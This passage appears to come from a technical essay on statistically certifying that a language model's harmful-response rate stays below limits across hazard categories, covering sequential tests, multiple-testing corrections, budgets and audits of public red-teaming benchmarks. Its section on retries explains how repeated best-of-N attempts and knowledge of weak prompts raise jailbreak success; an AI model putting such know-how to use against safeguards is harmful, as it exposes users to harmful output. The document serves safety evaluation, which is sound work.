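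The method allows each category i to have its own threshold θ_i. If a failure in one category does ten times as much damage as a failure in another, the tester can set the first category's threshold ten times lower. The ideal number of samples for certifying a passing model is then the sum of ln(1/δ)/d(p_i, θ_i) over categories. Each category can still use the full δ, as with a common threshold.

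Suppose ten categories fail 0.1% of the time and have a limit of 1%, while two more serious ones fail 0.01% of the time and have a limit of 0.1%. The ideal total is about 13,400 tests, two thirds of them in the two serious categories. A limit of 1% everywhere would reduce the total to 5,100, but the serious categories could then fail ten times as often and still be certified. With a limit of 0.1% everywhere, the failure rate of the ten ordinary categories would equal the limit, so the test would probably never end.

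Severity also varies within a category. Mohandas suggests giving each response a severity score and counting a failure only if the score is above a set level. A tester could then allow 1% of responses to be harmful but only 0.1% to be severely harmful. The same responses supply both counts, so the test needs only the larger of the two sample sizes. Mohandas also proposes checking the requirements in order of priority and moving to the next only after the previous one has been met.

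Limiting the *average* severity score instead usually takes more tests, because a few responses with very high scores can dominate the average. Haroon and Fleming had this problem with weights that reflected reward instead of severity. With weights from about 0.14 to 7.4, they estimated that a certificate would need about 6,700 labels, while their unweighted certificate used 200.

### What the limit means when users can retry

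A failure rate describes one attempt, but users can try again. If each attempt fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in N attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If the failure rate is 0.1%, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 independent attempts is about 63%. Keeping that chance below 1% would require a failure rate of about 0.001%, and showing that would take roughly 300,000 tests without a failure.

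The formula is correct for someone who draws a new prompt from the test distribution each time. Someone who repeats the same request faces a different risk, because a category's failure rate is an average over prompts whose own rates may differ widely. Every prompt in a category might fail 0.1% of the time, or one prompt in a thousand might always fail while the others never do. Both categories have a failure rate of 0.1%, so a certificate doesn't distinguish them. The next table shows the share of prompts that have failed at least once after N attempts each. The middle case uses a *Beta distribution*, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with most prompts well below the average and a few far above it.

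| Attempts per prompt | Same rate for every prompt | Rates vary (Beta, α = 0.4) | One prompt in 1,000 always fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 8.6% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 73% | 0.1% |

For a given average failure rate, variation between prompts always lowers the share of prompts that fail at least once. The formula therefore gives an upper bound on how often someone who repeats a randomly chosen prompt will get a failure. The bound doesn't apply to someone who knows which prompts are weak, who needs only one attempt in the last column.

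Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the Beta distribution to predict the effect of many attempts from a few. Under this model, the share of requests that have *not* yet failed after N attempts is approximately

$$\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

for large N, where α and β describe the shape of the distribution and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to all positive numbers. The share falls as a power of N, much more slowly than the exponential fall of (1 − p)^N. A small α means that many requests have a failure chance close to zero, so the fall is slower still.

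The Beta method was tested on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, with two older models, three ways of making attempts and two judges. It used 100 attempts per request to predict the share of requests that would fail at least once in 1,000 attempts, and its predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed failure rate into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N, was off by 12.04 points. It allows for differences between requests, but treats any request with no failures in the first 100 attempts as one that will never fail. In one case, 92.6% of requests failed within 1,000 attempts, while the simpler method predicted 77.2% and the Beta method 89.4%.

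A lower failure rate on a single attempt does not guarantee a lower risk over repeated attempts. Feng and colleagues found that one method of making attempts succeeded less often than another on the first try but more often by the fifteenth. Likewise, if two models have the same certificate, the one that fails less often on a single attempt could be more likely to fail once users retry.

A prediction of this kind depends on the assumed curve and on the set of requests, so it is not a certificate. A tester who needs a guarantee for users who retry can instead define one test as N attempts at one randomly drawn prompt, and count it as a failure if any attempt produces a harmful response. The threshold then applies directly to the risk after N attempts, and all the earlier guarantees hold. This requires up to N times as many responses. With 100 attempts per prompt and a limit of 1%, the zero-failure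 rule needs 299 clean tests, or 29,900 responses.

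## How the number of categories changes the cost and the error rate

If all K categories are equally far below the limit, certifying a model takes K times as many tests as certifying one category. With failure rates of 0.1% and a limit of 1%, each category takes about 445 tests on average, so 12 categories take about 5,300 and 100 take about 44,500. When failure rates differ between categories, adding thirty categories at 0.1% takes about as many tests as adding one at 0.8%.

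For a failing model, the earlier lower bound doesn't depend on K, because the ideal tester goes straight to the worst category. Simchowitz, Jamieson and Recht (2017), in *The Simulator*, show that bounds of this kind are misleading at ordinary error levels. They consider a tester who has to name the arm with the highest mean (here, the worst category). The tester knows the full list of rates, but not which category has which rate. Suppose the results are normally distributed with variance 1 and the worst category is a distance Δ above all the others. Averaged over all arrangements of the categories, the number of tests is then at least, up to constant factors,

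$$\max\left\{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\Delta^2},\ \frac{K}{\Delta^2}\right\}.$$

The second term is the number of tests needed to find out where to test, and it is larger than the first unless δ is exponentially small in K. If one category fails 3% of the time, a tester who rotates through the categories until that one has been tested 230 times will run about 2,700 tests in total with 12 categories and 23,000 with 100.

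### Why the certificate needs no correction

Running many tests usually raises the chance of at least one error. If 12 categories all have failure rates exactly at the limit, and the tester runs an independent test at δ = 5% in each, the chance that at least one category wrongly passes is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. With 100 categories, it is over 99%.

The all-pass certificate avoids this problem, as Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, proves in a few lines. Suppose the model should not get a certificate. Then at least one category, say j, has a failure rate at or above the limit. The tester issues the certificate only if every category passes, including j, so

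$$P(\text{false certificate})=P(\text{all }K\text{ pass})\le P(j\text{ passes})\le\delta.$$

K does not appear in the result, so each test can use the full δ. The proof doesn't assume independence, so the tests can share prompts or a judge as long as each is valid on its own. Statisticians call this an *intersection–union test* because the certificate requires the intersection of K events (every category passes) and the hypothesis it rejects is a union (category 1 is over the limit, or category 2 is, and so on).

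Berger's example is upholstery fabric, which must meet separate standards for properties such as strength, shrinkage, colourfastness and flammability. Berger and Hsu (1996), in *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets*, apply the same method to trials that compare two versions of a drug.

Berger shows that even when every category must pass, the error probability can reach δ if one category is just over the limit and the rest are very good. With the zero-failure rule and 299 tests per category, a model with one category at exactly 1% and eleven that never fail gets a false certificate 5% of the time. With two categories at 1%, the probability drops to about 0.25%. Berger also draws on a 1952 theorem by Erich Lehmann, which covers continuous measurements under some further conditions. According to the theorem, no test with the same δ passes good products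 more often than requiring every measurement to pass, as long as better results can never turn a pass into a refusal.

### When errors can add up

Suppose eleven of the twelve categories pass and the tester wants to publish a list of those eleven. The list is wrong if *any* category on it is over the limit, so every category adds a chance of error. Under the *Bonferroni correction*, the tester runs each test at δ/K, so the probabilities of the K possible errors add up to at most δ, whether or not the tests are independent. The table shows how many clean tests each category needs under the zero-failure rule, with θ = 1% and δ = 5%.

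| Categories | All-pass certificate | List of passing categories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 299 |
| 12 | 299 | 546 |
| 100 | 299 | 757 |

For 100 categories, the totals are 29,900 and 75,700 tests. If the tests are independent, an exact calculation saves only about three tests per category at K = 12.

A full classification needs the same correction, because any of its K verdicts could be wrong. Each betting account must reach K/δ instead of 1/δ, which is 240 for 12 categories and 2,000 for 100. For a category at 0.1%, the average number of tests rises from 445 to about 810 with 12 categories and 1,130 with 100. The correction adds ln K to the evidence required from each category, so it matters less as δ gets smaller, which is why it does not appear in the lower bound for full classification.

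Chi, Turrini and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs*, tested mathematical models of network protocols and similar systems against 28 requirements. They computed three bounds for each requirement and wanted all 84 to hold together with probability 97.5%, so they had to correct for the number of bounds. For 27 of the requirements, their method missed no violations in 256 random samples, which gave an upper bound of 3.1% on the rate of missed violations. If they had needed only one bound at the same error level, it would have been 1.4%.

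Refusing a certificate also needs a correction, because any category can trigger the refusal and a model that should pass has K chances of a false alarm. *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn’s “Blood Simple” with a response by Senn* (2014) calls this the union–intersection case, in which each test must be stricter than the overall error level. The box rule of Kaufmann and colleagues therefore requires about ln(1/δ) of evidence in every category for a pass, but about ln(K/δ) in one category for a refusal. With 12 categories and a bet on a 4% failure rate, the account for a failing verdict has to reach 240. Five failures in the first 52 tests are enough, compared with three in the first 40 when there is only one category.

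For a category that fails 3% of the time, the correction raises the ideal number of tests needed to refuse certification from 230 to about 416 with 12 categories and 577 with 100. Kaufmann and colleagues let the tester divide δ unequally, as long as the shares are fixed in advance. A tester who suspects the weapons category could give it half of δ, and would then need about 280 tests to show that its failure rate is above the threshold if that rate is 3%.

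Some of these extra tests are unavoidable when the tester has to name the worst category. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if one category is worse than K − 1 identical ones, any valid procedure must test it a number of times that grows with ln K. With fewer tests, some of the other categories would look just as bad by chance. The minimum for most of those other categories is much lower, so an adaptive tester doesn't need the full ln K increase in each one. The constants in the theorem are too loose to give a useful number for 12 categories.

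A tester who wants a list of passing categories can avoid the correction by testing the categories in an order fixed in advance and stopping at the first one that doesn't pass, as Learn Then Test does with cut-offs. But one early category that doesn't pass keeps every later one off the list.

### Controlling the share of wrong passes

A weaker goal is to limit the *false-discovery rate*, the average share of listed categories that don't belong on the list. For independent tests, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure ranks the categories by the strength of the evidence that they pass and lists the top k, where k is the largest number for which the top k all pass at level kδ/K.

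If 90 out of 100 categories have no failures, this level is 4.5%, and each needs 309 clean tests instead of the 757 that Bonferroni requires. But a list of 90 categories could contain four or five that are over the limit without breaking the guarantee. Such a list may be acceptable for deciding which categories to investigate further, but it doesn't support a claim that every listed category is safe. If all 100 categories pass, the level is δ, and the tester can also issue the all-pass certificate.

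### The chance that a good model passes

The intersection–union argument limits false certificates, but it doesn't help a good model pass. A model that fails 0.1% of the time in each of 12 categories has a 74% chance of passing any one 299-test check, but only a 2.8% chance of passing all twelve. With 100 categories, the chance of passing them all is about one in ten trillion. To pass all twelve checks 95% of the time, a model would need a failure rate of about 0.0014% in each category, which is about 1/700 of the limit.

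Fixed plans that allow a few failures do much better. The next table is for the same model, with θ = 1% and δ = 5%.

| Tests per category | Failures allowed | One category passes | All twelve pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 74% | 2.8% |
| 473 | 1 | 92% | 36% |
| 628 | 2 | 97% | 73% |
| 773 | 3 | 99.2% | 91% |
| 913 | 4 | 99.8% | 97% |

For a 95% chance of certifying the whole model, the smallest fixed plan uses 628 tests with one category, 913 per category with twelve, and 1,182 per category with 100. A fixed plan therefore needs more tests per category as the number of categories grows, even though δ needs no correction.

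Sequential methods that can continue after a failure solve this problem with fewer tests. Betting accounts that bet on a failure rate of 0.1% and have no limit on the number of tests will eventually certify every one of these categories. Certifying all twelve takes about 5,300 tests on average, less than half of the 10,956 needed by the plan with 913 tests per category. The tester should expect about five failures, but each one only delays the certificate.

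Wald's test with a lower boundary can still fail to certify a good model. If it wrongly rejects each category with probability β = 5%, all twelve pass only 54% of the time. To certify a good model 95% of the time, the tester has to divide β by the number of categories, but δ can stay the same.

### What finer categories buy

The certificate also covers any mixture of the categories. Let w_i be the share of prompts in use that come from category i. If every p_i is below θ, then

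$$\sum_i w_i\,p_i<\theta\sum_i w_i=\theta,$$

whatever the shares are. The overall failure rate stays below the limit even if users' interests change from one week to the next.

An average measured on a fixed mix may not hold when the mix changes. In the first example, where the twelfth category fails 4% of the time, the overall failure rate rises from 0.425% to about 2% if half of all prompts come from that category. A claim that the average is below the threshold for every mix must also hold for a mix made up entirely of one category, so it is the same claim as the certificate. When the K categories are alike, certifying every category takes K times as many tests as certifying the average for one known mix.

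Splitting a category extends this protection to changes in the mix of requests within it. Suppose a privacy category consists of ten equally common types of request, nine with a failure rate of 0.1% and one with 5%. The category's overall failure rate is 0.59%, which is below the limit. But if the share of the bad type doubles to 20%, the overall rate rises to 1.08%, which is above it. Testing the ten types separately would reveal the bad type but would require more tests. It would also change the standard, since a model whose failure rates are below the limit in 12 broad categories may exceed it in some of 100 narrow ones.

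### Overlapping categories

A request for help with stalking someone could belong to both the privacy and violent crime categories. Such overlaps don't affect the error guarantees, because neither Berger's argument nor Bonferroni's assumes independence, but the guarantee for mixtures can fail when categories overlap.

When two categories overlap, both can have failure rates below the limit while their union has a rate above it. For example, if two categories share half their prompts, and the model never fails on the shared prompts but fails on 1.8% of the others, each category has a failure rate of 0.9% and passes at a limit of 1%. If a tester combines the two sets and counts each shared prompt once, only a third of the prompts are shared, so the overall rate is 1.2%. Assigning every prompt to exactly one category prevents this.

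When categories overlap, the tester can run fewer tests by drawing prompts from a common pool and counting each result in every category the prompt belongs to. This requires each category's test distribution to be the pool restricted to that category's prompts. Reusing results from the privacy test in the violent-crime test would not be valid, because the privacy test includes only those violent-crime prompts that also involve privacy.

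The saving is largest when a judge checks every response for every type of harm. Jiang, Hatano and Takimoto (2025) study a problem of this kind in *Multi-Objective Good Arm Identification with Bandit Feedback*. Each sample gives a score on each of M criteria. If the arms are candidate models and the criteria are types of harm, the task is to find a model that meets all M limits or report that none does. The leading term in their bound on the number of samples grows only logarithmically with M.

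Their confidence bounds correct for every combination of model and criterion, which is more correction than naming a good model requires. By Berger's argument, correcting for the number of models is enough, because a bad model has to pass its worst criterion before the tester can wrongly name it as good. Without that correction, a developer who tests ten versions and releases whichever one gets a certificate has up to ten times the stated chance of a false certificate.

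If the same responses are scored for 12 harms, and each harm occurs in just under 1% of them, almost 12% of the responses could contain some harm. The mixture guarantee doesn't cover this case because it applies to categories of prompts, not types of harm.

### Pooling results from similar categories

If 12 categories have had 100 clean tests each, the 1,200 tests together show with 95% confidence that the average failure rate across the categories is below 0.25%. But a single category could account for all the failures, so its own rate could be as high as 3%. The 100 clean tests in that category alone give almost the same bound.

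To certify every category from pooled results, the tester has to assume that the categories have similar failure rates. If no category's rate is more than three times the average, the 1,200 clean tests show that every rate is below 0.75%. The same tests can hardly check this assumption, because a category that fails 2% of the time still produces 100 clean tests in a row 13% of the time. Statistical models that treat the rates as draws from a common distribution depend on a similar assumption and can miss an unusually dangerous category.

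Pooling results to refuse a certificate, as in the aggregate rule of Kaufmann and colleagues, does not need this assumption, because if the average failure rate is over the limit, at least one category must be over it. A tester can also use results from one category to choose bets in another, since a poor bet doesn't weaken the guarantee. If eleven categories have had failure rates near 0.1%, the tester can bet on 0.1% in the twelfth and certify it after 332 clean tests, instead of the 449 needed with bets spread over all rates below 1%.

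### Certifying each property or a weighted sum

Certifying a weighted average of the failure rates takes far fewer tests than certifying each rate separately. If the tester picks the category for each test at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, the results behave like those of a single category whose failure rate is the weighted average. In the example with ten categories at 0.1%, one at 0.5% and one at 0.8%, the average with equal weights is about 0.19%. Certifying that it is below 1% takes about 600 tests in the ideal case, compared with 20,200 for all twelve categories. But the average can be low even when one category is far over the limit.

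Chi and colleagues compare similar options for finding violations. Each of their tests draws random operating conditions for a system and checks which requirements it violates. They ask how many tests, k, will bring the expected number of undiscovered violations down to a target ε. If each test has a probability of at least a_j of revealing a violation of requirement j, the rule based on a weighted sum requires

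$$\sum_{j=1}^{M}w_j(1-a_j)^k\le\varepsilon.$$

The alternative to the weighted-sum rule divides the target equally among the M requirements, so each term in the sum must be at most ε/M. If every term meets that limit, the sum is at most ε, so the weighted-sum rule never needs more tests. With all weights equal to 1 and a target of 0.1, the weighted-sum rule saved one test for four of the ten groups of systems and none for the other six, with totals between 9 and 14 tests. In a synthetic comparison where violations of the easiest requirement were twice as likely to appear as those of the hardest, the saving rose from 12% with two requirements to 22% with 16. When all the requirements were equally hard, there was no saving.

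The weighted-sum rule saves samples by letting the hardest requirement use most of the allowed error probability, which weakens the guarantee for that requirement. With two requirements and a total allowance of 10%, equal shares limit the chance of missing a violation to 5% for each requirement. Under the weighted-sum rule, the chance for the harder one could be almost 10%.

A tester can use the same idea in a full classification by dividing δ unequally among the categories. Let T\* be the sum of the inverse distances and w_i be category i's ideal share of the tests. The best split gives category i an error level of w_i δ, and the ideal total becomes

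$$T^*\left[\ln\frac{1}{\delta}+\sum_i w_i\ln\frac{1}{w_i}\right].$$

The second term in the brackets replaces Bonferroni's ln K. It equals ln K when all categories are alike and is smaller otherwise. For the same twelve categories, it reduces the total by 21%, from about 36,900 tests to 29,100. The tester has to choose the split before seeing any results, for example based on an earlier version of the model. A poor split requires extra tests, but the overall error level stays at δ because the individual levels still add up to δ.

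## Planning a budget and reporting when it runs out

A fixed-confidence procedure has a known error level, but the number of tests it will need is unknown, so a tester who has to request a budget must estimate that number separately. A bad estimate changes how likely the tester is to finish within the budget but does not weaken the certificate.

### Estimating the total

The tester first guesses each category's failure rate from an earlier version of the model or a small pilot, then adds up ln(1/δ)/d(p_i, θ) over the categories. For the running example (a 1% limit, δ = 5%, ten categories at 0.1%, one at 0.5% and one at 0.8%), the sum is 20,200 tests.

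The guess that matters most is the one for the most expensive category, and a pilot is poor at providing it. With 100 pilot tests, the 0.8% category produces no failures 45% of the time and looks as cheap as the others. With 300 tests per category this happens only 9% of the time, but the pilot then takes 3,600 tests in total. Even then, two failures in 300 are compatible with any rate from about 0.12% to 2.1%. The cost varies enormously over that range:

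| True rate of the last category | Tests in that category | Total for all twelve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 3,200 | 9,600 |
| 0.8% | 13,800 | 20,200 |
| 0.9% | 57,300 | 63,700 |

If the true rate is 1.2%, the model should not pass, and showing this takes about 28,900 tests in that category. A pilot can separate the categories that will probably need few tests from those that will probably need many, but the tester should work out the budget for the second group at several possible rates.

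These totals also depend on the tester betting on the true rates. Spreading the bets over all rates below the limit raises the average in the example from 20,200 to roughly 28,000.

### Allowing for unlucky runs

The number of tests varies a lot between runs on the same model. For a tester who bets on the true rate p, its standard deviation in one category is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{v\,\ln(1/\delta)}{d(p,\theta)^3}},\qquad v=p(1-p)\left[\ln\frac{p(1-\theta)}{\theta(1-p)}\right]^2,$$

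where v is the variance of the change in the logarithm of the account per test. In a 0.1% category the average is 445 tests and the standard deviation about 230. In the 0.8% category they are 13,800 and about 10,900. One run in ten would need more than roughly 34,000 tests for all twelve categories, or 45,000 with spread bets. A tester who budgets for the average will therefore often run out.

A single cap on the total number of tests works better than a separate cap for each category. Suppose the tester has 5,900 tests for the ten categories at 0.1%. If each category gets 590 tests, each category passes 90% of the time, but all ten pass only 36% of the time. If the categories share the 5,900 tests, all ten pass about 97% of the time, because the tests left over from categories with no failures go to those that had one or two.

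### Keeping the pilot separate

The tester can use the pilot to choose the bets, the order of testing, the division of δ and even the limit. The certification run should then use new prompts from the same distribution, and every account should start at one dollar.

Counting the pilot only when it goes well raises the chance of wrongly passing a category. Suppose a tester runs 100 pilot tests and plans to use the zero-failure rule, which requires 299 clean tests. If the pilot is clean, the tester counts it and runs 199 more. If it isn't, the tester discards it and runs 299 new tests. A category that fails exactly 1% of the time then passes with probability 8.1% instead of 5%.

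A tester who doesn't want to waste the pilot data can commit, before the pilot begins, to including it in the test. The tester then starts with bets spread over many possible failure rates and adjusts later bets as results arrive.

If the tester drops a category because its pilot went badly, a certificate based on fresh data is still valid for the remaining categories, but it no longer covers the category most likely to fail.

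### What a cap does to the guarantee

A cap on the budget does not raise the chance of a false certificate. A category over the limit has at most probability δ of *ever* reaching 1/δ, so its probability of doing so before the cap is also at most δ. The cap only makes some categories inconclusive that would have received a verdict later. For the same reason, the cap can change during testing. A tester can stop early after losing funding or continue after getting more, even if the results so far influenced the decision. Extending a fixed-size plan in this way breaks its guarantee, as the section on testing one category showed.

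To continue an inconclusive run, the tester keeps the old balance. If the tester instead abandons the run and opens a new account at one dollar, the new attempt has its own 5% chance of a false pass, and the combined chance over both attempts is almost 10%. A report should therefore list every attempt, including abandoned ones.

### Reporting an inconclusive category

For each unresolved category, the tester should report the number of tests, the number of failures and the confidence sequence's current upper bound on the failure rate. Suppose the category with a 0.8% failure rate has had 80 failures in 10,000 tests when the budget runs out. A confidence sequence that spreads its bets over all rates below each possible limit gives an upper bound of about 1.1%. The tester would then report "inconclusive at 1%: 80 failures in 10,000 tests, failure rate below 1.1% with 95% confidence".

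That statement is much more useful than "not certified", which would also describe a category with 10 clean tests. If the same kind of bound is lower for every other category, the tester can also claim that every category's failure rate is at most 1.1%.

The Clopper–Pearson bound for the same results is 0.96%, which would have passed under a plan fixed in advance. Switching to that bound after the account falls short gives the category a second chance to pass.

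### Methods for a fixed budget

Some bandit methods are designed for a budget that cannot change. The best known for classifying every category is *APT*, by Locatelli and colleagues, the method from which the APT-G rule in the earlier comparison takes its name. In terms of failure rates, it works as follows:

1. Test every category once.
2. After each result, compute √n_i (|p̂_i − θ| + ε) for every category, where ε is half the width of the band in which mistakes don't count.
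3. Test the category with the smallest value next.
4. When the budget runs out, label a category "below" if its observed rate is below θ, and "above" otherwise.

The value in step 2 measures how clearly the results so far place a category on one side of the limit. A good fixed allocation would make n_i(|p_i − θ| + ε)² equal across categories, and APT approximates this with the observed rates. With θ = 1% and ε = 0, suppose every category has had 50 tests, with one failure in one category and none in the others. That category's observed rate is 2%. If it has no more failures, APT keeps testing it as its rate falls past 1%, and returns to the others after about 150 more tests, when the rate is 0.5%.

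APT doesn't require a budget set in advance, so the tester can stop at any time. In simulations with ten categories, 500 tests and a limit of 50%, only methods that used information about the true gaps did better than APT.

For pass-or-fail results, the error bound of Locatelli and colleagues is

$$P(\text{any wrong label})\le\exp\left(-\frac{T}{16H}+2\ln\big[(\ln T+1)K\big]\right),\qquad H=\sum_{i=1}^K\frac{1}{(|p_i-\theta|+\epsilon)^2}.$$

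This is not a certificate, because H depends on the unknown failure rates. APT always gives an answer, however weak the evidence. After 24 tests with no failures, two in each of 12 categories, it would label every category "below". Estimating H from the same results doesn't help, because a dangerous category that has had few failures so far by chance will appear safely below the limit.

A declared band gives a guarantee whatever the failure rates are, because every term in H is then at most 1/ε². But the guarantee requires far too many tests when failures are rare. With 12 categories, a limit of 1% and a band from 0.8% to 1.2%, the APT bound falls to 5% only after about 680 million tests. Dividing the tests equally and calculating the errors from the binomial distribution gives the same guarantee with about 250,000. The difference comes from the APT bound's large constants and its use of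 squared gaps, so it is weak evidence of how well APT performs in practice.

*Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* (Balagopalan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a fixed-confidence method finds the best arm with about A ln(1/δ) samples, it can be converted into a fixed-budget method that needs at most that many, up to logarithmic factors, for the same error probability. The conversion doesn't require the value of A. The new method divides the budget into stages and runs the fixed-confidence method in each, starting with an extremely strict error level and relaxing it from stage to stage. Each run stops when its share of the budget is gone, and the new method returns the answer from the first run that finishes before then.

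The theorem covers only the search for the best arm, which here would be the category with the lowest or highest failure rate. The construction might extend to comparisons with a threshold, but the paper does not prove this. If no run finishes, the method of Balagopalan and colleagues returns an arbitrary arm. That is acceptable when the goal is to be right as often as possible, and they point out that the fixed-budget setting does not require a certificate. A safety tester with no finished run has to report an inconclusive result instead.

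### Testing in large batches

Testers often run thousands of prompts in parallel or send responses to human judges in rounds, so they can change the allocation only between batches. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, because they are only checking the accounts less often. If they fix the order of the tests within a batch beforehand, they can go through the results one by one in that order afterwards and pass any category whose account reached 20 partway through.

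Testing in batches leads to some unnecessary tests. If the tester checks a category with a 0.1% failure rate after 500 tests, then 1,000, then 2,000 and so on, certification takes about 680 tests on average instead of 445. With a single batch, the tester has to choose the number of tests for every category in advance. Without good guesses about the failure rates, that takes as many tests as equal sampling.

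Tuynman and Degenne study how few batches are enough. Their method first tests all arms equally and works out a range of plausible means for each. It then calculates how many samples the hardest case within those ranges would need. If that number is above the current allowance, it doubles the allowance and tests further. Otherwise it runs one more batch, split among the arms in the best way for that case, and checks whether it can stop.

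For thresholding, the average number of batches is at most log₂(T\*/T₀) + 5, where T₀ is the initial guess at T\*. This limit is about 15 batches for a problem a thousand times harder than guessed, and five if the tester knows T\* in advance. Tuynman and Degenne also prove that any method with a near-minimal number of samples needs this many batches, apart from slowly growing factors. The equal testing at the start uses many samples when there are many categories, and they conjecture that a more adaptive start would use fewer.

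Very large batches can waste samples even when the theory supports them. In an experiment on finding the best of ten arms at δ = 5%, Tuynman and Degenne's method used fewer samples than a rival that is optimal as δ goes to zero. They attribute the difference to the rival's batches, which seem too large for an ordinary error level.

### How much a clean result is worth

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works in the other direction, starting with a given number of tests without a failure and asking what they can show. Kaur says the mathematics in this single-author preprint is elementary and goes back to a 1983 result on zero counts. The paper's contribution is applying that result to the design of safety tests.

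Kaur compares two hypotheses about a model. Under the dangerous one its failure rate is p, and under the acceptable one it is rp, with r = 0.5 in most of the examples. A clean result in n independent tests multiplies the odds of the dangerous hypothesis by

$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^n.$$

The next table uses 520 tests, the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. It compares a result with no failures to a result with one.

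| Dangerous rate p | Clean result multiplies the odds by | One failure multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

A clean result is strong evidence against a failure rate of 1% but very weak evidence against 0.01%. Kaur also concludes that a clean result carries more evidence than a single failure when p is above about 0.13%. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion is easy to misread. At 1%, both results count against the dangerous hypothesis, because a model that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times in 520 tests. A single failure both raises the odds of danger and carries less evidence than a clean result only when p is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

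The main result is a limit on what any feasible number of tests can show. If the tester can run at most N tests and wants a clean result to multiply the odds by τ or less, the rate p has to be at least about

$$p_{\min}\approx\frac{\ln(1/\tau)}{N(1-r)}.$$

With N = 100,000, r = 0.5 and τ = 0.5, this rate is about 1.4 in 100,000. Below it, even 100,000 clean tests would not halve the odds of the dangerous hypothesis. Kaur argues that developers should rely on other kinds of evidence for harms this rare. The figure depends on the settings, and running a million tests would make it ten times lower.

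### How this differs from a certificate at level δ

Kaur's criterion concerns how far a result should shift someone's beliefs, while δ limits how often a procedure passes a bad category. The two are closely related, because 1/Λ₀ is the balance of the betting account after n clean tests with a bet on the rate rp. Requiring Λ₀ ≤ 5% at a dangerous rate of 1% therefore means testing until the balance from betting on 0.5% reaches 20. That takes 595 clean tests, about twice the 299 of the zero-failure rule, because the tests must separate 1% from 0.5% specifically.

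The setting τ = 0.5 is much weaker, since it corresponds to a balance of only 2. A category with a failure rate of 1.4 in 100,000 would still produce 100,000 clean tests about 25% of the time. With δ = 5%, 100,000 clean tests can certify a limit no lower than about 3 in 100,000.

Kaur derives τ from the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, τ should be 1%. This takes 915 tests without a failure for a failure rate of 1%, and 9,204 for a rate of 0.1%. A δ-level certificate doesn't require prior odds, but without them it can't give the probability that the model is unsafe.

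The same formula applies to adaptive red-teaming if one trial is a whole campaign by an expert or an automated attacker. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts when the dangerous rate is 0.1%. If the campaign succeeds against 90% of both, its failure provides no evidence about which kind of model was tested. These success rates are illustrative, and measuring the real ones requires models already known to be dangerous or acceptable. A failed campaign doesn't bound the failure rate on a stated distribution of prompts, so it can supplement a certificate but not replace one.

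### The audit of eight test suites

Kaur applied these calculations to eight public test suites with 250 to 2,100 items each. Kaur first calculated the probability that each suite would detect the difference between two models with failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. The probability ranged from 14.9% to 59.3%, and was 22.6% for AdvBench and 18.7% for HarmBench, which has 400 prompts. Reaching 80% would require about 3,700 prompts for each model.

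Bounding the failure rate of a single model is easier. Seven of the eight suites have the 299 prompts needed for a limit of 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. A model that fails 0.1% of the time would show no failures 59% of the time on AdvBench and 73% of the time on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts.

The audit has two weaknesses. Kaur assumed the failure rates instead of measuring them, so the percentages reflect each suite's size, not its quality. The smallest suite, XSTest, and the largest, SafetyBench, also don't measure harmful responses. XSTest measures unnecessary refusals, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test.

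The audit reports sample sizes for whole suites, so the evidence for each category is weaker than those figures suggest. If AdvBench's 520 prompts were split evenly into 12 categories, each would have about 43. Finding no failures in a category would then show only that its failure rate is below 6.7%.

### What published evaluations support

AILuminate is much larger, with 12,000 prompts listed by MLCommons for its official test. If these are split evenly among the 12 hazard categories, each category has 1,000. Observing no failures in 1,000 prompts gives a 95% upper bound of 0.30% on a category's failure rate, which is low enough for a limit of 1% but not for 0.1%, the fixed limit for the top grade. A system that fails 0.2% of the time in a category would show no failures in 1,000 prompts 14% of the time.

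Even for the overall rate, showing with 95% confidence that it is below 0.1% requires an upper bound below 0.1%, not just an observed rate below it. Eleven failures in 12,000 give an observed rate of 0.09%, but the upper bound is 0.15%. A system could have at most six failures in 12,000 and still meet the requirement.

According to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, the AILuminate family now has 59,624 test prompts and has covered 109 models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that several frontier models earned "Very Good" or "Good" under normal use, and that safety fell for every model tested with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). Both grades are relative to a reference system, so an upper bound on the failure rate can't be calculated from them without the underlying counts.

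Developers also publish results by category, as OpenAI did in November 2025 for GPT-5.1's benchmarks on disallowed content. For GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, OpenAI states that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If every request not refused counts as a failure, the observed failure rate is 8.5%. The upper bound depends on the number of requests, and would be about 12.5% for 17 failures in 200 and 9.6% for 170 in 2,000.

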